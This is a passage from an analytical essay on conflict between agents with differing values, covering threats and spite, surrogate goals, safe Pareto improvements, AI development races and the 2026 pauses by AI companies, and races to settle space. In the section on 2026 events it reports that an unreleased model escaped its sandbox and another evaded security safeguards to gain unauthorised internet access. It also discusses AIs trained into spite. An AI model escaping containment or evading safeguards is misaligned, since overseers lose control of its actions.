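The argument fails on the views in the first and third rows. On those views, threats cause little loss, and a linear actor would usually lose far more because others control most of the resources. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that bads may outweigh goods for a practical reason: some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them. This seems the most worrying way for bads to outweigh goods, since a threatener will look for whatever its victim minds most per unit of resources used. Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out, because people too scrupulous to make threats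 may still have to give up resources to others who do.

The 1% is invented and is the least certain figure in the calculation. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that very little has been published about threats, partly because researchers hesitate to spread knowledge that can make threats more likely. They say they have not studied the subject closely themselves, but they still think preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

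### Spite

Alice is indifferent to Bob, but some actors may want others to lose. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. We can represent it with a negative regard weight *w*.

If Alice applies this weight to Bob's losses, carrying out her threat is worth −5 − 50*w* to her. This is positive when *w* is below −0.1, so she would mistreat the animals even if she could not extract any payment, and her offer to stop becomes a kind of trade. Bob can still pay her to leave the animals alone, but the payment she requires rises with her spite, from about 13 units at *w* = −0.5 to 22.5 at *w* = −1.

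Spite could arise from contests that reward relative success. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses tournaments in which people submit strategies for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an entrant's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, it puts a weight of −1 on the opponent's score and gains as much from lowering that score as from raising its own. An AI trained on such rewards might also be spiteful in other settings, though this is speculative.

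Spite can also be useful. A spiteful Alice needs no commitment to make her threats credible, so an actor that wants others to fear it has a reason to build spiteful agents. Potential victims have a similar reason. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions caring intrinsically about punishing extortionists as a possible defence, which would be a form of conditional spite.

An actor with a weight below −1 would give up a unit of its own to destroy one of its rival's. In the bargaining model from the previous section, suppose both sides have a weight of −1.5 and an equal chance of winning a war, and that fighting would destroy 10 units of each side's resources. Each side counts its own loss as −10 and the other's as +15, so both see the destruction as a net gain of 5. A insists on at least 52 of the 100 units and B will let A have at most 48, so no peaceful division satisfies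 both.

When the two sides' weights differ but both are below 1, our extension of the model gives the bargaining range a width of

(*c*A + *c*B) × (1 − *w*A × *w*B)/((1 − *w*A) × (1 − *w*B)).

A bargain therefore exists only if the product of the weights is below 1. An indifferent actor can avoid war with a spiteful one by giving it a large enough share. For example, if A's weight is −1.5 and B is indifferent, any division that gives A between 52 and 60 units prevents war. No division prevents war between two actors whose weights are both below −1.

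### Refusing to pay

If Alice knows before committing to a threat that Bob will never pay, she does not make one, because she could only lose 5 units by it. But if she cannot tell Bob from other people and thinks that more than a fifth of them pay, she threatens him anyway, and he loses 50 units by refusing instead of the 20 he would have lost by paying.

Bob also needs a rule for recognising threats, and Baumann thinks it is quite hard to tell them apart from mutually beneficial trades. Bob may reject honest offers if his rule is too broad, or give in to disguised threats if it is too narrow. Two AIs can also clash if they define extortion differently, just as they can if they have different ideas of a fair deal. Baumann adds that threateners may punish anyone who adopts a policy of refusing, to discourage others from doing the same, because refusal takes away what they hoped to gain. Refusing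 also doesn't protect Bob from an Alice with a weight below −0.1, who would do the harm anyway.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal is meant to make threats harmless if they are carried out, though others can still make them. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. An agent adopts a pointless goal, such as preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If it cares about this as much as about its original goals, others can threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening those goals.

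Suppose Bob hands his decisions to an AI agent that objects to the sphere exactly as much as to the mistreatment of animals. The agent pays 70% of the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses. If she threatens the animals, Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 units. If she threatens to make the sphere, his expected loss is 14 units, all of it from payments, because the sphere itself does him no harm. Alice expects to gain 12.5 units either way, so she has no reason to resist the change.

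This works only if carrying out the sphere threat takes Alice about as many resources as carrying out the original one. If it takes more, she will go back to threatening the animals, and if it takes fewer, she will make more threats. The relative amounts may change as technology does. Baumann's later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, lists private information about how attractive the two threats are as a main obstacle.

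Alice must also believe that the agent minds the sphere. Once the agent does, it has a reason to hide that, so Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it or building the goal into an AI from the start. When more people are involved, a threat to make one person's sphere doesn't put pressure on their whole family the way a threat to kill them does.

A spiteful threatener would not accept the substitute. At *w* = −0.5, Alice gains 20 units by mistreating the animals but loses 5 by making a sphere that does Bob no harm.

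In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios and tested whether models gave in to threats to burn money as often as they gave in to ordinary threats. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead.

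Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked worst. Further training on examples and a three-step procedure worked much better, and about equally well. In the procedure, the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version with no record of the earlier steps, so it cannot dismiss the threat on the grounds that the original was harmless. When burning money came up without any threat, the procedure changed the models' responses by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

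These results show that models can imitate the required behaviour in simple cases. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money is. The experiments also did not test whether a threatener would switch to threatening the surrogate.

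### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) called safe Pareto improvements. These change how the parties bargain so that, however they would otherwise have bargained, nobody ends up worse off and someone may end up better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who are about to fight over territory but could instead hold a lottery for it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on those odds, but not on a fair division.

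DiGiovanni and colleagues then study programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default demand, and if the demands clash, the programs switch to a better outcome that both are programmed to accept. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. The first slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first user and 3 to the second, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant demands its own user's favourite slot, they can fall back on the third slot instead of failing to meet.

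The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate. A central assumption is that nobody punishes a program for being willing. Each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could gain without another losing. In the example that payoff is only 1, and the paper shows that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general.

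Making failure less harmful could also encourage tougher demands. In our game of chicken, the same guarantee would raise the payoff from a crash from 0 to 2. A driver would then never do worse by holding firm than by swerving, so both might hold firm and get 2 each instead of the 3 each they could have had.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by preserving the players' incentives. In one of their versions of chicken, the players get 3 each if both swerve, 5 and 1 if only one does, and −9 each if neither does. Instead of driving, they write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. They commit to swerving in reality whatever they write, and to making payments that give each of them what their written choices would have earned:

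- If one writes "dare" and the other "swerve", the second pays the first 2, which leaves them with 5 and 1.
- If both write "dare", each pays 12 to an outside investor, which turns 3 into −9.

The investor buys the right to these payments in advance. In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, both dare in one game out of 36 on average, so the right is worth 24/36 = ⅔ per game. If the players sell it for that price and split the proceeds equally, each is ⅓ better off in every outcome. Because this gain is the same whether they dare or swerve, they have no reason to play differently.

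A scheme like this exists for almost every game except those in which the total payoff is always the same, as it is between fully opposed actors. It assumes that players can make large payments without loss, that the investor cannot influence their choices, and that they do not learn the price until afterwards. Several improvements may be possible, and choosing among them is another bargaining problem. Payments tend to make that problem harder.

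All these schemes need commitments that the other side can trust, although *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies versions in which the parties can verify the commitments afterwards. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely to be used, followed by a research agenda in April.

### Laws against threats

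A law could punish anyone who makes a threat, as laws against blackmail do within states. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that actors with different values would all agree to such a law, or that it would last.

In the surrogate-goal example, before Bob adopts the goal, Alice expects to gain 12.5 units from threatening him, and he expects to lose 29. If he could threaten her just as effectively, each would lose 16.5 units overall, and both would support a ban on threats. But if Bob can damage little that Alice cares about, the ban would leave her worse off. Bob could pay her to accept it, but that would give her the proceeds of extortion in advance. The ban would also need an enforcer able to punish the strongest actor, and that enforcer could make threats of its own.

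## Races to be first with a dangerous technology

Rivals who never threaten or attack each other can still cause a disaster that none of them wants. If several teams are developing a powerful but dangerous technology, and the first to finish gains far more than the rest, each has a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. The paper is about AI, but its model fits any race with a large prize for finishing first.

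### The race model

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

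A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because a team that is merely indifferent to its rivals can have an enmity of 1, the highest value in the paper. If the winner gets all the resources and the losers get none, a team with regard weight *w* values a rival's victory at *w*, so its enmity is 1 − *w*. For an indifferent team, *w* = 0 and enmity is 1.

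### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, it gets just under *s* − *Δ*, its chance of building a safe AI.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*).

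Letting the leader win is at least as good when *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is above 1. For a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

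The teams might reach these levels in small steps. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both start with complete safety. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which gives it a payoff of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader then cuts a little to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. The leader still wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, but the chance of disaster is now 60%.

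A lead of 0.2 means the leader is ahead by a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions take ten weeks, that is a two-week lead. Technology can therefore raise or lower the risk. If it helps followers copy the leader's methods, leads shrink and the race becomes more dangerous. If AI systems can do safety testing in a fifth of the time, a leader with a two-week lead can finish all of it before the others catch up.

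The paper leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. By the same reasoning, including them would not make this version of the race worse. At an enmity of 1, the follower is already willing to give up all its precautions to win, and a leader with a safety level of 0.2 can still beat it. But a more hostile follower would have a stronger motive to sabotage the leader, and the model does not include sabotage.

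### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the top team's average lead over the second is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* and enmity are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the situation in AI research at the time, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

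The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2, so teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

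In the first row, a team that knows nothing about capabilities gains nothing by cutting its safety. A cut of one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it already had an even chance of winning, and a win is now one point more likely to end in disaster, so the expected loss cancels the gain. If the two teams know they are only 0.1 apart in capability, a small cut can decide the race, and the leader has to drop its safety to 0.1. The leader takes some risk whenever the gap is below 1, which happens three times out of four.

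The model has some exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know everyone's and 78% if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Here only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

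The advice to keep capabilities secret is hard to reconcile with Fearon's theory of war, in which private information is one of the main dangers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder building trust and reaching agreements. The teams in their model cannot make agreements, so information can only help them race.

### When disaster is much worse than losing

In the model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than defeat. This is a strange assumption for a technology that might kill everyone, including the team.

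*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, so *W*, the winner's advantage, works like enmity. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be far more than 1. The stronger state is more likely to win but not certain to, and either state can improve its odds by racing while the other pauses.

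If the winner's advantage is 1 and luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas give these equilibria:

| Cost of catastrophe | Evenly matched states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Two evenly matched states can both hold back once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Up to a ratio of about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above that ratio, each will pause whatever the other does.

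When the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%. The leader accepts this because racing would bring a greater risk of catastrophe. The follower races because the pause gives it a chance of winning that it would not otherwise have.

To see how much the severity of a disaster matters, we extended the race model by adding a harm *C* that a disaster does to every team. The leader's safety then becomes *Δ* × (1 + *C*)/*e*, again with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses complete safety once *C* reaches 4, but a leader that is 0.02 ahead does so only once *C* reaches 49.

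In a close race, the two models still give different results because their players have different choices. Armstrong's teams can reduce safety slightly to get just ahead, while the two states in the moratorium paper can only race or pause. The paper defends this limit by arguing that governments make coarse decisions. That seems reasonable for a national ban, but a company can easily cut a few days from its testing schedule.

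The paper also assumes that a pause removes all the risk. In its formulas, after both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The pause is therefore more like a delay that always ends in safe superintelligence than a permanent ban. If researchers had not solved the safety problems by the end of the delay, pausing would be worth less than the model implies.

Pausing is more attractive when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. This measure captures how unpredictable the winner is, because one of the states always wins in the formulas. The paper presents it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

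In practice, the race depends on how bad a catastrophe seems to the people in charge. The paper argues that concern is rising and cites, among other evidence, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited and would probably shrink further with more states in the race. Public concern also does not show that a president would accept a rival's victory to avoid a 15% risk.

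### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous because it makes war between great powers more likely, raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and could undermine liberal democracy.

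A race creates a risk of preventive war, in which one side attacks a rival before the rival becomes too strong. The race model leaves out such attacks because its teams can respond to a leader only by cutting their own precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

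Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which is structured like a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. However, a decisive advantage also makes winning more valuable. A state would give up the chance to race alone only if it thought the dangers outweighed the prize, and leaders who share Katzke and Futerman's two starting beliefs can still disagree about that. One leader might expect a rival to detect the project and attack it, while another might expect to finish unnoticed. In the moratorium model, when racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause only if the loss from a catastrophe is above about 1.6. When the risk is 1%, the loss must be above about 3.8. A leader who is optimistic about safety could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while a more worried one is in a stag hunt.

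### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a rough test of these models, although the racers were companies as well as states. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. By June, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, it had pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Both decisions fit a race, or a stag hunt in which the players don't trust each other.

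Other companies' actions fit this pattern less well. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

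At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had already proposed a five-step scheme for AI developers to pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, two months after an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually some coordination with China. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

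Support of this kind is easy to offer, even for companies that intend to keep racing. Altman went further by promising to let evaluators into OpenAI. But he also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when it delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

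### How well the models fit

In the race model, a leader delays for safety by as much as its lead allows and no more. Amodei's account of an earlier delay fits this well. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that delays in this way can still be racing, because its lead is what makes the delay possible.

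The November delay is harder to explain. New models have typically held the top score on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a typical lead. In the race model, a follower would also have no reason to pause, because only the winner's safety affects the outcome. If the companies were close and cared mainly about winning, the model would predict very little safety from either.

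One explanation is that the companies think losing control of AI would be much worse than losing to each other, as the moratorium model allows. For example, OpenAI wrote in its 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits on superintelligence that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

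The pauses may also have benefited the companies themselves. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying pre-training partly to protect its models' weights from theft, and a stolen model would wipe out its lead. OpenAI's two pauses followed security failures that could have harmed its business if they had continued. A company in a race would still fix problems like these.

The delays may also have set Anthropic back less than they seemed to. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two of its models on 9 November. It also decides itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. On the other hand, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had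 moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

These explanations can all be partly true. The pauses are good evidence against the most extreme version of the race, in which companies cut every precaution they can, but they do not show that either company would knowingly let a rival win.

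Both companies also want common rules, which makes sense whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. OpenAI said that its September pause set it back against competitors and that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Such rules would clearly need penalties only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

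A joint slowdown could also serve the companies' commercial interests. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, mentions the argument that slowing down would save money because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. It adds that regulators might treat an agreement among competitors as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Altman had said in September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting safety work.

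Governments behaved much more like racers. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead to manage that risk, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party. His answer would help show whether he sees a trust dilemma or thinks stopping would be a mistake even if everyone did it.

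### Sharing information about progress

OpenAI's proposal is also a test of the race model's advice about information. It would set capability thresholds for AI systems, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. It suggests comparing systems by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. OpenAI has promised to publish its own results regularly.

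In the race model, publishing these results would usually make disaster more likely, because each company could see how close its rivals were. But no one can enforce a limit on capability without measuring capability. Publishing therefore makes most sense if companies have already agreed to the limits and face a penalty for crossing them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

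A company that can see its rival testing carefully has less reason to rush. Evaluators inside the companies could confirm that a pause was real without publishing how capable the models were. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that the companies have given them less in practice, partly to protect their intellectual property.

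## The race for unclaimed resources in space

Rivals racing for unclaimed resources can use up the prize by racing for it, whereas teams racing to build a dangerous technology risk a disaster along the way. Economists call a resource open access when anyone can take it and nobody can enforce a claim to it in advance. Fish in an unregulated sea are one example, and distant stars may one day be another.

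Suppose an unclaimed star is worth 100 units to whichever of two civilisations arrives first, and the one that spends more builds the faster ship. If both plan to spend 20 units, either can win the star by spending 21, which gives the other a reason to spend 22. No fixed level of spending is an equilibrium. Instead, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, so that its rival cannot narrowly outbid it. On average, each spends 50 units, so together they spend the star's full value.

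The race can waste resources even if neither civilisation wants waste and both are indifferent to each other. If both have a regard weight of *w*, together they spend 100 × (1 − *w*) units on average. Fully aligned civilisations (*w* = 1) spend nothing, because neither minds who gets the star. Fully opposed ones (*w* = −1) spend an average of 200 units on a star worth 100, because each also values keeping it from the other.

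### Why the fastest colonists end up in front

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how space would be settled under open access. In the model, a seed is anything that can travel between stars and start a colony, and an oasis is a star or other concentration of resources. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds, which fly past many nearer oases before landing. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because claims are hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

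Hanson assumes only that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that expansion lasts long enough. The colonists at the front will then be those whose choices moved them forward fastest, whether or not they valued speed itself.

If seeds fly a distance *x* and a new generation lands every *T* years, the frontier advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The colonists at the leading edge are the ones who

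maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1,

where *G* is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next generation's oases. A family of colonies with *G* below 1 would die out. The growth function is

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*).

- *s* is how long the colony grows before it launches its seeds, including the time the original seed took to stop. The time between generations, *T*, is therefore *s* plus the flight time, *x*/*v*, where *v* is the seeds' speed.
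- *R*(*s*) is the resources the colony has by then, after paying for its launch facilities.
- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on the seed's speed and its hardness (how well it withstands collisions).
- *A* is how many seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight, on average. It rises with distance and also depends on speed and hardness.

*R*/*C* is the number of seeds launched, and dividing by *A* gives the number that survive.

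For example, suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light and half of them are lost every 10 light-years. The table shows how far a colony can send its seeds and still expect one survivor. The figures are invented.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance with one survivor | Years between landings | Average speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 40 light-years | 100 | 40% of light speed |
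| 40 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 240 | 41.7% |
| 100 | 32,768 | 150 light-years | 400 | 37.5% |

The best choice is to leave after 40 years, when growth is slowing. The colony then launches 1,024 seeds and loses 1,023 of them on average.

It could lose fewer seeds by making shorter flights. If its seeds flew only 90 light-years, an average of two per colony would survive and the number of colonies would double every generation. But they would advance at 40.9% of light speed, and after 10,000 years they would be about 76 light-years behind colonies that made the longer flights. Whenever colonists at the front have more than one surviving seed each, some of them can fly a little further or leave a little sooner and still replace themselves, so they pull ahead and become the new front. At a stable leading edge, *G* is therefore exactly 1, and nearly everything the colonies grow goes toward replacing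 seeds that die in flight.

Colonists will also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If seeds were half as vulnerable, 32 would do the work of 1,024 over 100 light-years, so each would be worth making even if it took up to 32 times the resources of an ordinary seed. In Hanson's example, a million of these tougher seeds are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

### What the race leaves behind

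Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson expects few colonists to stay there and build lasting civilisations, because those who fall behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. He compares the colonisation wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The wave would use up the resources that support fast growth and leave others, perhaps including most starlight and most of the mass of stars.

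This would also explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and energy. One survey he cites examined 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. A wave of alien colonists could have passed through long ago and missed our solar system. The simpler explanation, which he acknowledges, is that civilisations able to start such a wave are extremely rare.

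Hanson does not estimate what share of all resources the race would destroy. If the slow-burning trunks hold most of the mass and energy, the share could be tiny, and slower settlers could use the rest later. He admits that he has not modelled slower waves carefully, but he calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed, would reach less than half the volume.

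*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later essay by Hanson, describes much livelier regions behind the front. If colonies occasionally leave behind a few colonists who give up the chase, those colonists can develop their oasis and then resettle deserted ones nearby. Leaving them behind takes so little from the race that selection acts only weakly against it. A region's development would then depend for a long time on who the leading colonists left there. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

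### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In one reply to the wildfire picture, two neighbouring civilisations start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start creating good lives.

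Planning to turn to welfare later barely slows the Eudaimonians. Any self-replicating probe must carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, and the instruction to turn to welfare later might add a billionth to its data. Since data is a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind.

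The Locusts would run out of new galaxies before the Eudaimonians' small lag became important, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the farthest reachable distance at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years. If probes could keep reaching unclaimed galaxies forever, even this small lag would be decisive, because the Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the Eudaimonians.

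How much a lag matters depends on its size compared with the distance between the two starting points. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart and suffer no random delays. For stars 10 billion light-years away, whichever civilisation starts on the nearer side has a head start of up to 10 light-years. Our arithmetic gives the following shares:

| Eudaimonians' speed penalty | Lag at 10 billion light-years | Share of stars at that distance they reach first |
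|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.95% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 45% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 0% |

The argument therefore holds only if the penalty is much smaller than one in a billion. If random delays from collisions and uneven distances between stars were much longer than the lag, they would bring the split back towards half. If those delays run to centuries, as seems plausible over such distances, the Eudaimonians could tolerate a larger penalty.

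Hanson has accepted that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever is left unburned, if it is patient. The group must compete as hard as everyone else at first, and use its oases for other things only once they are too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thinks this takes a lot of foresight and self-control, although patience may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person.

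### Keeping the goal through every copy

The Eudaimonians also need their probes to keep the same goals throughout the journey. If each hop is 100 light-years, a journey of 10 billion light-years takes 100 million generations. If each new copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of its goals changing, about 10% of lineages would have changed by the end, and practically all of them would if the chance were one in a million.

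Digital copying can be far more reliable than biological reproduction, since probes can compare redundant copies and correct errors. Probes may also go through far fewer generations. Sandberg describes earlier work with Armstrong in which one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends others to the stars around it. Selection would have little effect over only two hops. Much of Hanson's conclusion depends on his assumption that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one flight.

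Error correction prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop colonists from changing their minds. The Eudaimonians could instead tell their probes to obey later orders, which would travel at the speed of light and catch up with them. The Eudaimonians could then launch before deciding exactly what they want, but this would also make the probes easier for enemies to subvert. As *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out, settlements that are safe from physical attack could still receive a misaligned AI or a harmful ideology as information.

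### Holding what has been settled

Waiting is pointless if Locusts can take a settled system later, but Hanson thinks even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The invader has to send its forces across enormous distances, while the defender has a whole local economy to draw on.

Invaders also have to brake at their destination. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they cannot count on finding anything there to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking and accelerate that fuel too. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87% of light speed needs a launch mass of at least 3.7 times its payload if it brakes with a perfect rocket, or about 64,000 times its payload with a fusion rocket. Settlers heading for an empty star also have to brake, but they don't face attack when they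 arrive.

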